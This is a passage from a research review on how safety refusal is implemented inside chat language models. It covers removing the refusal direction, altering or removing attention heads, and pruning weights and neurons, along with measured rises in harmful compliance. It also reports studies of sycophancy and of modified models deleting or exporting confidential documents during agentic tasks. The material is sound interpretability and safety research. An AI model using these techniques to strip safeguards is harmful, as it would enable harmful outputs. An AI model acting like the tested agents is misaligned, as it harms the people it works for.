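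The SFT model's 79% may be the most interesting result on fragility, because this model kept about four-fifths of its refusals after its own refusal direction was removed, while the instruct model kept almost none after losing its own. A badly estimated direction doesn't fully explain this, because removing the SFT model's direction from the instruct model cut the instruct model's refusal rate from 98% to 36%. Perhaps the SFT model had other ways to refuse. The comparison doesn't establish that preference optimization makes refusal more fragile, because it covers only one pair of models, and the SFT model is not an earlier checkpoint of the instruct model. The two had different training data from the start.

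The results for truthfulness were different. Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction as the difference between average activations on true and false statements, and the directions from the three Llama models were very similar. The base model's direction classified statements from the instruct model's activations with accuracy within 3.8 percentage points of the instruct model's own direction on all six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base direction also flipped the instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as its own direction did. Du and colleagues again tested transfer only from the base model to the post-trained model, but the directions are so similar that the reverse would probably work too. The contrast with refusal fits the layer experiments, in which mathematics and recall depended on the same layers before and after post-training. Predicting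 text already requires base models to distinguish true statements from false ones, but gives them much less need to refuse.

### Base models that have already seen chat data

One objection to the experiments on base models is that pretraining may already have taught some of these models part of what post-training usually teaches. Qwen2's developers say they mixed instruction data into its pretraining data and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Critics suspect the same of Qwen1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content, which may also have made compliant answers to harmful requests rarer. Any model trained on web text from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was probably also trained on some of ChatGPT's refusals. If the objection is right, a base model that refuses is not evidence that ordinary text teaches refusal.

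Models trained on data from before ChatGPT also refuse. The first LLaMA-7B refused about half of the harmful requests, and Pythia-12B, trained on a public text collection from 2020, refused 13%. Phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common online, and a model that has never seen chatbot text could still reasonably predict that an assistant would turn down a harmful request.

That rebuts the claim that contamination explains all refusal in base models, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that chat models simply reuse a mechanism from pretraining. The LLaMA base model's refusals were short and blunt, and when its own refusal direction was added, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't fulfill it. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction also failed to suppress refusal in the LLaMA base model. It worked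 only in the Qwen and Gemma base models, whose training data is in dispute.

### Whether the findings conflict

At first sight, it is hard to see how base models can express the chat model's refusal direction while their own refusal direction points somewhere else. But the two findings are mathematically compatible. Let r be the chat model's direction as a unit vector, and b the difference between the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If harmful prompts produce more activation along r in the base model, then

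b · r > 0,

because b · r is exactly the gap between the two average projections. So b must have some component along r. It can still point mostly elsewhere.

As a made-up example, suppose r = (1, 0) and b = (1, 4). The base model then separates harmful from harmless prompts by one unit along r, but the cosine between b and r is only 1/√17, or about 0.24. Projecting b's direction out of an activation that lies along r leaves 1 − 1/17, or 94%, of its component along r, so the chat model's refusal would barely change.

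The other four units could come from differences in topic or style between the two sets of prompts, which have nothing to do with refusing. Post-training might then strengthen the component along r, so that the chat model's mean difference points mostly along r. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* finds that post-training strengthens the refusal signal in MLP layers, which would fit this explanation.

This explanation is incomplete, because adding b to the chat model also adds b's component along r, yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 8% of harmless prompts when Du and colleagues did this. The component may have been too small, or the chat model may use a different direction. Du and colleagues also took the Llama base and instruct directions from different token positions, which could make them look less alike. That can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma directions came from the same layer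 and position and the base direction still failed.

Most plausibly, pretraining gives models a representation of harm and, in some models, a tendency to refuse, and post-training makes the link between the two much stronger. The strength of that link before post-training seems to vary by model.

### Twelve models with the same training data

Comparing one base model with one chat model can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three base models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data from different random seeds. They then trained four chat models from each base model, using the same safety training (SFT followed by DPO) and changing only the order of the examples.

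The resulting twelve models answered 22 to 30% of plainly worded harmful requests. Removing each model's own refusal direction raised this to 80 to 98%, and almost none of the responses were incoherent. Removing a random direction, tested in three of the models, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The team then removed directions borrowed from other models and expressed the result relative to the model's own direction:

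relative effect = (compliance with borrowed direction removed − intact compliance) / (compliance with own direction removed − intact compliance).

A value of 1 means that the borrowed direction worked as well as the model's own, and 0 means that it did nothing.

| Source of the removed direction | Mean relative effect | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training order | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
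| Different pretraining run | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Different pretraining run, after rotation | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Different pretraining run, after a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

Directions from different pretraining runs were nearly at right angles, so, as expected, they failed when transferred between models without adjustment. The axes of a network's activation space are largely arbitrary, and two runs can represent the same thing along different ones. To correct for this, the team fitted a rotation that lined up the two models' activations on the same texts. A rotation preserves lengths and angles and can't create a refusal direction, so the effect must come from the borrowed vector. As a check, the team also fitted a rotation using mismatched prompts, and it had very little effect.

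Even so, the rotated direction may not be the same as the model's own. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to the nearest candidate refusal direction had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, directions with a cosine above 0.9 had relative effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that a rotation can transport the direction, but they do not claim that the models share a single direction.

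The most informative result about the origin of the refusal direction comes from four rounds of post-training from one base model, which produced almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. But all four used the same examples, so either the base model or the safety data could explain this. Du and colleagues compared two Llama models post-trained from the same base model on different data. A direction taken from one worked only partially in the other, which suggests that the data matters too. Chang and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the structure exists before post-training.

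The experiment also measured the intact models. In all twelve, the further a jailbreak prompt (one worded to get around refusals) moved the activation along the refusal direction, the less often the model complied. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to −0.78.

The random seed could explain why one chat model is a few percentage points more fragile than another. In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues measured how often 150 models, covering 25 sets of pretraining data, complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The compliance rates of two post-trained copies of one base model had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for different pretraining runs on the same data, barely above the 0.779 for runs on different data. A single model's average compliance rate had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points as an estimate for its pretraining data. The automated judge overcounted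 compliance on these prompts, but human labels on four of the models also showed closer agreement between copies of one base model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of these experiments treat refusal as one behavior. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some of these refusals concern safety, such as refusing to help with crime or to write hate speech. Others respond to incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

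Adding any one of the directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removal was more selective, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Something else must support those refusals.

Joad and colleagues also removed each direction in turn and counted how many previously refused requests, drawn from all the categories, the model no longer refused. Removing the general safety direction stopped only 14.1% of these refusals in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma-2-9B, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that safety refusals collapse when this direction is removed. Removing the most effective of the eleven directions stopped 39.1% in Llama and 14.1% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 69.5% in Llama, 81.1% in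 Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen-7B.

Geometry explains part of the mixture's advantage. Suppose the eleven directions are unit vectors and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Their average then has a cosine of √(6/11), or 0.74, with each of them. Projecting one kind's direction out of another removes 25% of the other's squared length, but projecting out the average removes 55% from each, so the average is the best single direction to target.

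This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Arditi and colleagues, who reduced refusal in the same Llama model to 1%. They drew their harmful instructions from several datasets, so their direction was already a mixture to some extent, and they tested it only on harmful requests. One direction can control refusal of harmful requests without controlling all other refusals.

Some of the distance between the eleven directions may also come from differences in the prompts rather than in the refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four prompts matched for topic and format. Each set contains a question the model can't answer, a similar request it shouldn't answer, and a harmless variant of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at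 the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from the activations identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not much better than guessing. A direction computed from safety refusals may therefore affect knowledge refusals more than a direction computed from knowledge refusals affects safety refusals, although classification accuracy alone can't establish that.

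### What else changes when refusal goes

Benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics can miss changes in how a model acts. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) asked models to summarize and log a company's confidential documents. The models also had tools for sending email, exporting documents and altering or deleting files. In 64 scenarios, the documents revealed serious wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. The team ran each scenario five times and compared four open-weight models with publicly available versions described as "abliterated", the popular term for models whose refusal direction has been removed.

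| Model | Contacted outsiders: original | Contacted outsiders: refusal removed | Any misaligned action: original | Any misaligned action: refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.5% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.4% | 6.9% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 86.3% |

The Mistral model almost stopped contacting outsiders, meaning emailing a regulator, journalist or law enforcement agency, while the Llama model continued as before. The overall rate of "misaligned" actions, which include outside contact and actions such as exporting or deleting documents, fell in two models and rose in the other two. Whether an AI system should report its operator's wrongdoing is debatable, so less outside contact isn't clearly a loss of alignment. But it is a large change in behavior that a test of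 refusal would not detect.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the modified Mistral and Llama models belong to the Dolphin series, whose developers generally remove refusals by fine-tuning on new data rather than by directional ablation. The largest drop and the unchanged rate may therefore both reflect that training. The Gemma and Qwen models are better evidence about removing a direction, but their results differ. Outside contact fell by 84% in Gemma, while the small decline in Qwen could easily be chance. Qwen's completion of its assigned logging task also fell from 97.3% to 74.8% of all runs, so part of the change in its behavior may come from general damage to the model.

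Arditi and colleagues consider it possible that the refusal direction partly represents harm. If it does, that could explain Gemma's result, because a model that no longer represents expired medicine as dangerous would be less likely to alert anyone. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and it would not explain why Qwen hardly changed.

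## Removing the attention heads that matter for safety

The refusal direction describes a change in a model's activations, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network produce that change. Attention heads are an obvious candidate because they carry information from the words of a request to the position where the model starts its answer. Several chat models failed to refuse some requests after researchers removed 2 to 5% of their heads, and one older model often failed to refuse after they altered a single head. Another team removed up to 20 heads and saw almost no effect. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the heads and what they did to them.

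### One head in Llama 2

The most striking result comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They score a head by how much the model's response to a harmful request q changes when they intervene on it:

score(q, h) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t)),

where p(t) is the intact model's probability for the next token t, p′(t) is the probability after the intervention on head h, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Intact chat models begin their refusals in only a few ways, so the team takes a large change as a sign that the model is moving toward compliance. But the score has no sign. A head that only affects whether a refusal opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" could also score high, so the team checked the selected heads by generating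 full responses.

For each harmful request, researchers altered the highest-scoring attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, changing about 0.006% of the model's parameters. The harmful compliance rate, averaged over three sets of requests, rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, it rose from 27% to 55%.

These figures depend on the prompt format. The team used a simple template that labels the request as a query and leaves room for an answer, without a system prompt or the markers from Llama 2's chat training. With the official chat format and a short system prompt, the same kind of intervention raised compliance from 0% to a little over 30%. The team left system prompts out of the main experiment because instructions alone can produce refusals. Given safety instructions and a few example exchanges, the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B base models complied with at most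 about 5% of harmful requests.

The scoring was crude, but it probably didn't inflate the result much. A response counted as a refusal if it contained any of about 40 phrases, including "However" and "In fact", and very short or repetitive responses didn't count as compliance either. The team also altered each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn, and most changes had a negligible effect, which works as a control. Altering the important heads lowered scores on five general benchmarks only a little.

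This is still an early result on a model from 2023, and it may not hold for newer ones.

### Altering a head without removing it

The intervention behind the 64% figure is not ablation in the usual sense. At token position i, a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors v(j) computed from the tokens so far,

o(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j),

where the attention weights A(i, j) add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues intervened in two ways. In one, they shrank the vectors v(j) until the output was practically zero, which amounts to zero ablation. In the other, they made all the weights equal, so that o(i) became the plain average of the v(j). The head then still adds something to the residual stream, but it can't give a dangerous word more weight than any other. The jump from 4% to 64% came from equal weights.

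The team compared both interventions on two sets of harmful requests, altering up to five heads. They chose the heads either separately for each request, using the score above, or once for the whole set. To choose heads for a whole set, they found the main axes along which the model's last-layer activations vary across the harmful requests, then picked the heads that rotated these axes the most when altered. The table gives the percentage-point increase in harmful compliance for Llama-2-7b-chat, with one figure per set in each cell.

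| Choice of heads and intervention | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same heads for all requests, equal weights | 63 and 58 | 72 and 68 | 66 and 63 |
| Same heads for all requests, output near zero | 1 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 3 and 0 |
| Heads chosen per request, equal weights | 66 and 62 | 33 and 39 | 56 and 52 |
| Heads chosen per request, output near zero | 7 and 3 | 32 and 41 | 28 and 44 |

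Removing one head's output entirely raised compliance by at most 7 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract information about harm from the request, and that other parts of the model can compensate for the loss of their output. Another possible explanation is that the averaged output gives later layers wrong information, while removing the output only deprives them of information. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The two interventions' lists of the ten most important heads also barely overlapped. The headline result therefore shows that tampering with one head can break refusal in this model, but not that refusal needs that head.

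### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, did remove heads completely, and they removed many more of them. They ranked the heads by how much each one writes along the refusal direction r:

s = |o · r| / ‖r‖,

where o is what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the request. For each of 50 harmful requests, they computed this ranking afresh, removed the highest-scoring heads and had a safety classifier judge the response.

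The harmful compliance rate rose substantially in all four models after they had removed a moderate number of heads. For each model, they also show a request that the intact model refused and the ablated one answered:

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads removed in the example | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 40 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 50 | 4.9% |
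| Qwen2-7B | 784 | 40 | 5.1% |

These single examples show that removing this many heads can make refusal fail, but not that it generally does. They also don't establish that Qwen-7B is the most fragile of the four models.

With about 200 heads removed, the responses became very short or incoherent. Qwen-7B also began to say that it was sorry but didn't know what the user meant. It did so in 4% of responses with 100 heads removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Phrase matching would count these responses as refusals, and a safety classifier would probably rate them harmless, so refusal could seem to recover when the model was just breaking down.

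The study didn't compare its results with the effect of removing random heads, which is a serious gap when it removes as many as 200 heads. Two other experiments partly fill this gap. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that seemed to support refusal in a reasoning model, and removing them weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than removing random heads did. Son and colleagues removed the five heads that contributed most to the direction shared by safety and knowledge refusals. In all three of their models, the activations then moved less along that direction than when random heads were removed. But both comparisons measure internal signals, and a weaker signal doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

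### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues then tried to make refusal less dependent on a few heads. They fine-tuned each model on 256 harmful instructions, with the model's own responses as the targets, and randomly switched off each head half of the time. They doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the total about the same. Since any head could be missing, the model had to learn to refuse without relying on particular ones. The same training included harmless instructions, with all heads switched on, to preserve the model's other abilities.

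After the training, compliance with harmful requests rose much more gradually as the team removed heads. They computed a new refusal direction and a new ranking of heads for each trained model, so the improvement isn't just the result of removing the wrong heads. The trained models also resisted jailbreak prompts better. Before the training, one automated attack succeeded on 71 to 100% of requests, depending on the model. Afterward, it succeeded on 0 to 2% in three models and 21% in Qwen2-7B. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and the models didn't become consistently more likely to refuse harmless requests.

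It is unclear how much of this is due to switching off heads. The team compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models given the same extra training with all heads switched on. Ordinary safety training on 256 more examples might have produced some of the resistance to jailbreaks, though it seems less likely to explain why the models tolerated losing heads so much better.

### Why the results differ

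In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 top-ranked attention heads in each of three chat models. This reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals per model, and zeroing 20 random heads reversed none.

The difference is probably due in part to how each study ranked the heads. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much they attend to the system prompt, but a head can attend to safety instructions without contributing much to refusal. Huang and colleagues ranked heads by what they write along the refusal direction, which is more closely tied to refusal, but their score ignores the sign and could also select heads that push against it. The ranking method also affects where in the network the important heads seem to be. In the same Llama 2 chat model, Zhou and colleagues' method finds them mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues' method finds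 them mainly in middle and later layers.

The number of heads removed may matter too. Both studies tested Llama-3-8B, but Srivastava and Panda removed at most 20 heads, while Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful answer comes from a run with 50 removed. The example doesn't show whether removing 20 would have been enough, so both results for this model could be right.

Differences between models probably explain some of the rest. Son and colleagues found that the heads that contribute most to their shared refusal direction are in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but are spread over the early and middle layers in Gemma.

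Removing a head is different from altering what it attends to. Srivastava and Panda zeroed the heads and found little effect, and Zhou and colleagues also found little effect when they zeroed a single head. The two studies therefore agree about zeroing heads much more than their headline results suggest.

Self-repair could explain why zeroing does so little. Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose, λ, of the signal that a component carries. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is reversed. In four chat models judging whether statements are true, they measured how the contribution E of later components changed with the dose, and most followed a straight line:

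E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means that they offset part of the loss when the signal weakens. On this view, zeroing a head and equalizing its attention weights may weaken the signal by different amounts, and reversing a signal should do more damage than removing it. The experiment tested factual judgments, so it is only an analogy for refusal.

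An algorithm can also search for the most damaging combination, instead of ranking heads one by one. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeSeek* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which are newer than most of the models above. They report that removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised harmful compliance from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3.03% is 31 heads, which is within the range of the examples from Huang and colleagues. But the removed set also includes neurons, so the result doesn't show that removing the heads alone would have been enough. The loss of general ability is also larger than Arditi and colleagues typically measured after removing the refusal direction.

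Removing heads can also make a model refuse more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models that seem to recognize a harmful request in their reasoning but answer it anyway. A classifier trained on the models' activations predicted refusal through most of the reasoning, but the predicted likelihood of refusal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The team traced the drop to a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose outputs suppress refusal. Removing 3% of these heads brought harmful compliance below 10% in poorly aligned models, so the fragile behavior in these models was the tendency to comply.

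### Heads that carry the user's opinion

None of these refusal experiments compares the effect of a single head before and after post-training. The clearest such comparison is for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. This comparison also avoids the floor problem that affects refusal, because the base model is already sycophantic.

The researchers behind *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly until the prompt asserts a wrong answer. They took one head's output at the last token from a run without the opinion, inserted it into the run with the opinion, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer:

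effect = (Δ(patched) − Δ(opinion)) / (Δ(plain) − Δ(opinion)),

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. As a control, they ran the same test on prompts without an opinion in which two answers had swapped letters. Some heads in the first 17 layers had an effect only when there was an opinion, so they seem to carry the opinion. Heads in later layers had an effect in both tests, so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give.

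Both groups of heads already exist in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads are the same before and after post-training, as are nine of the ten strongest answer heads. But the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116, while the average for the answer heads rose only from 0.117 to 0.118.

The increase for a typical opinion head is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because the researchers picked the ten heads for their strength in the instruct model, which favors heads whose effects happened to grow. Across all the early heads, the effect in the instruct model rose by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model, compared with 1.01 for the late heads. The two models also received slightly different prompts, with the questions in chat format for the instruct model and in plain text for the base model.

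Post-training doesn't seem to amplify every kind of head this much. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared three pairs of base and instruct models, looking at the heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. The instruct models had more of these heads for most tasks, but their heads largely overlapped with those in the base models and had comparable effects.

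### What amplification implies for ablation

In the instruct model, the opinion heads are easy to remove selectively. Zeroing one of them raised accuracy on the questions with a misleading opinion by up to 44 percentage points, while accuracy on the plain questions fell by 6 points at most. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where more heads contribute, the best single removal raised accuracy on the misleading questions by only 16 and 18 points, respectively. The researchers didn't repeat the ablations on the base model, so the claim that the same removals would matter less there is an inference. Zeroing a head removes all of its functions, while replacing its output with its output from another run leaves its other functions in place.

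Amplifying a behavior makes it more fragile when the amplification is concentrated in a few heads, but not when it is spread evenly across the network. Suppose one head contributes 1 unit to a behavior and the rest of the network contributes 3. Removing the head leaves 3 of 4 units, or 75%. If post-training doubles only that head's contribution, removing it leaves 3 of 5 units, or 60%. If post-training doubles everything, removing the head leaves 6 of 8 units, which is again 75%, and the damaged model shows the behavior more strongly than the intact base model did. The sycophancy results suggest some concentration, because the strongest opinion heads grew more than the typical early head, although selection explains part of that difference.

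Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat stayed nearly as safe when they replaced its attention weights with those of the base model, so post-training probably changed its refusals mostly through other weights.

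## Removing the neurons and weights that matter for safety

An attention head often serves several purposes, so researchers have also looked for the source of refusal in smaller parts, such as single MLP neurons and single weights. In Llama 2's chat models, removing about 3% of the weights eliminated nearly all refusals but preserved some general ability. In the newer Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons usually changed the wording of a refusal but almost never produced a clearly harmful answer. Neither experiment included the same removal on a base model, so both measure selective fragility within a chat model and can't directly show whether post-training caused it.

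### Weights that matter for refusing but not for other tasks

The Llama 2 result comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses the paper's method. The team started from the observation that refusing also takes general ability, since a model has to understand a request for five steps to commit fraud before declining it. The weights that matter most for refusing may therefore matter just as much for everything else.

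To separate the two, they scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The score of a weight w is the average, over the examples, of

|w · ∂L/∂w|, with L = −log p(response | request).

The derivative is the rate at which the loss L changes with w, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. The team took the weights with the highest scores on refusals, excluded those that also scored high on ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. (They call individual weights "neurons", which in most other work means the units of an MLP.)

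They also removed *ranks*. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and it is possible to write the matrix as a sum of simpler ones, each of which can only output multiples of a single fixed direction. Each of these simple pieces is a rank, and the matrices in Llama-2-7B have up to 4,096 of them. Let S be the projection onto the output directions that matter most for refusals, and U the projection onto those that matter most for ordinary instructions. The part that the team subtracted from a matrix W is then

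(I − U) S W,

where I is the identity matrix. S picks out what refusals use, and I − U takes away whatever ordinary instructions use too. This resembles projecting out the refusal direction, except that every matrix has its own directions.

Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the harmful compliance rate of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0% to over 90%. In one example, removing less than 2.5% of the ranks raised the rate to 71% in ordinary use, and to 91% and 97% under two kinds of attack. The 13-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

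### How much general ability survived

Wei and colleagues measured general ability as average accuracy on six tests, where the intact 7-billion-parameter model scored 58%. After they removed weights, the score stayed above 50%, which they describe as a mild loss. But three of the tests have two answer options and three have four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A model that falls from 58% to 50% keeps 86% of its raw accuracy but only 61% of its accuracy above chance. Removing ranks gives better evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability, because the model in the example above still scored 58%.

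The team had to exclude the weights needed to follow ordinary instructions. When it removed all the weights or ranks with the highest safety scores, refusals disappeared, but accuracy fell to between 35% and 38%, which is the level of guessing.

The compliance rates are also uncertain, because Wei and colleagues scored responses by searching for refusal phrases.

They also deleted the weights with the *lowest* safety scores, which made the model slightly more resistant to attacks, perhaps because some of those weights help produce harmful answers. Deleting weights at random weakened safety and lowered accuracy below 50% once 10% of them were gone.

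Although removing the 3% is enough to break refusal, keeping those weights fixed during further training mostly failed to preserve it, which suggests that a small set of weights doesn't carry all of the model's safety. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests. It still complied with 89% when 67% of its weights were frozen, starting with the most safety-critical. Freezing helped only when the training was very short. With ten examples, it reduced compliance from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old ones.

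### Different requests identify different weights

The original experiment covered only Llama 2, and Wei and colleagues note that models trained in other ways might respond differently. It is also unclear whether the removed weights form a fixed "safety region". In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if such a region exists, any reasonable set of harmful requests should identify it. They computed the same scores in four chat models using ten sets of requests, then divided the number of weights selected with all ten sets by the number selected with at least one, so perfect agreement would give 1. They got 0.28 to 0.46, and 0.15 to 0.26 after excluding the weights used for ordinary instructions. They conclude that current methods don't identify a stable region, and that one may not exist.

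This measure is strict, though, because it falls as researchers add more sets. Suppose each of ten selections contains 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 unique to that selection. Together they contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 different weights, so the overlap is only 80/280, or 0.29, even though any two selections share 80% of their weights. The low figures are therefore compatible with many shared weights plus many others that depend on the particular requests.

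Some of the variation depends on subject matter. When each set of requests covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the method identified more similar weights for sets with more similar content, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 for this score and a related one. Part of what the method identifies may therefore be knowledge about the topic rather than a mechanism for refusing.

### Copying neurons from a safer model

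Removing neurons or weights tests only whether they are necessary for safe behavior. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether a small set of MLP neurons is sufficient to make a less safe model behave like a safer one. They took the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, trained each with SFT on conversations, and then applied DPO with examples of harmless and harmful responses. This gave them a base, an SFT and a DPO checkpoint of each model.

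For each neuron, they measured how much its activation differed between the SFT and DPO models on the same responses. They kept the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences, 3 to 6% of the total. Then they let the SFT or base model write an answer, and at every token they replaced only these neurons' activations with the values from the DPO model on the same text.

A separate model trained on human judgments scored how harmful the answers were. The table shows how much of the difference in harmfulness between each starting model and the DPO model disappeared:

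share closed = (score before copying − score after copying) / (score before copying − score of the DPO model).

| Model | Share closed, starting from base | Share closed, starting from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67% | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | 63% | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that the copied neurons restore over 90% of the DPO model's safety in the SFT models. That figure includes the safety that SFT had already produced, which is why the share for Gemma in the table is lower. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect.

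The base models gained less, probably because they differ from the DPO model by two rounds of training, and the team chose the neurons for what changed in the second. They still closed about two-thirds of the difference, which is a lot for models with no post-training. The later layers of a base model can evidently use these activations when they are supplied.

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons already exist in base models and that safety training makes use of them. This is less surprising given their training method, which could only rescale the activations of existing MLP neurons and left the original weights unchanged, so safety had to come from neurons that were already there. Their finding that a few percent of the neurons are enough is more informative, because the method didn't guarantee it. Most chat models are trained with methods that can change every weight, so their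 safety may be distributed differently.

These neurons are also much harder to separate from general behavior than the weights in Llama 2 seemed to be. The team trained another version of each model to be helpful, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were also among those that changed most in safety training. Copying the activations of these shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one made answers more helpful and more harmful, while copying in the other direction made them safer and less helpful. Removing these neurons would therefore probably affect both helpfulness and safety. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explores an alternative, which is to prune safety neurons during training so that refusal spreads to other parts of the model.

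### Fifty neurons that control the wording of refusals

A more recent method, from *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), needs far fewer neurons. It measures a model's tendency to refuse using only the first token of its response. The refusal score is the average logit of tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of tokens that usually begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure". A positive score predicts a refusal.

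To find the neurons behind this score, they slightly alter the dangerous words in a harmful request, which leaves it readable but makes the model less likely to recognize it as harmful. They then rate each neuron n by

I(n) = c(n) · Δa(n).

The first factor, c(n), is how strongly the neuron's output vector raises or lowers the refusal score, which depends only on the model's weights. The second, Δa(n), is how much the neuron's activation changes when words in the request are altered. A neuron's rating is near zero if either factor is near zero, even if the other is large.

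In Qwen3-4B, the team used 16 harmful requests to pick the top 50 of 350,208 neurons, or 0.014%. All 50 are in the last fifth of the network. Removing them lowered the refusal score by 64% on those 16 requests and by 57% on 200 new ones, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

Removing the 50 neurons had a quite different effect on what the model wrote. The format of its responses changed for about 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the team classified only three responses as compliance, and all three included disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning. For example, when asked about making a bomb, the original model said that it was unable to assist and warned that making a bomb is illegal, dangerous and unethical. Without the neurons, it gave only the warning.

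Both a search for refusal phrases and the refusal score, which covers only the first token, could easily count this as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues selected the neurons for their effect on that token, so it makes sense that removing them mainly changed how responses begin. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by contrast, removing the refusal direction at every layer and token position raised harmful compliance to about 85%.

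The three cases of compliance may understate the damage. Another 96 responses became "unclear", and some of these contained the start of what the user had asked for, such as an article denying climate change. Counting all 96 as harmful would raise the compliance rate from 0.6% to 19%.

Other results in the paper are also hard to reconcile with a rate near zero. On the 16 requests used to select the neurons, removing the top 50 turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the team counts there as compliance, and removing 1,000 turned all 14. Responses in that test were cut off after 60 tokens, and the neurons may have fitted these requests unusually well. But the result conflicts with the paper's claim that the standard refusal covers two deeper layers of safety, one of which is "indestructible". The safer conclusion is that removing 50 neurons seldom produced harmful answers on new requests.

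### What post-training may have added

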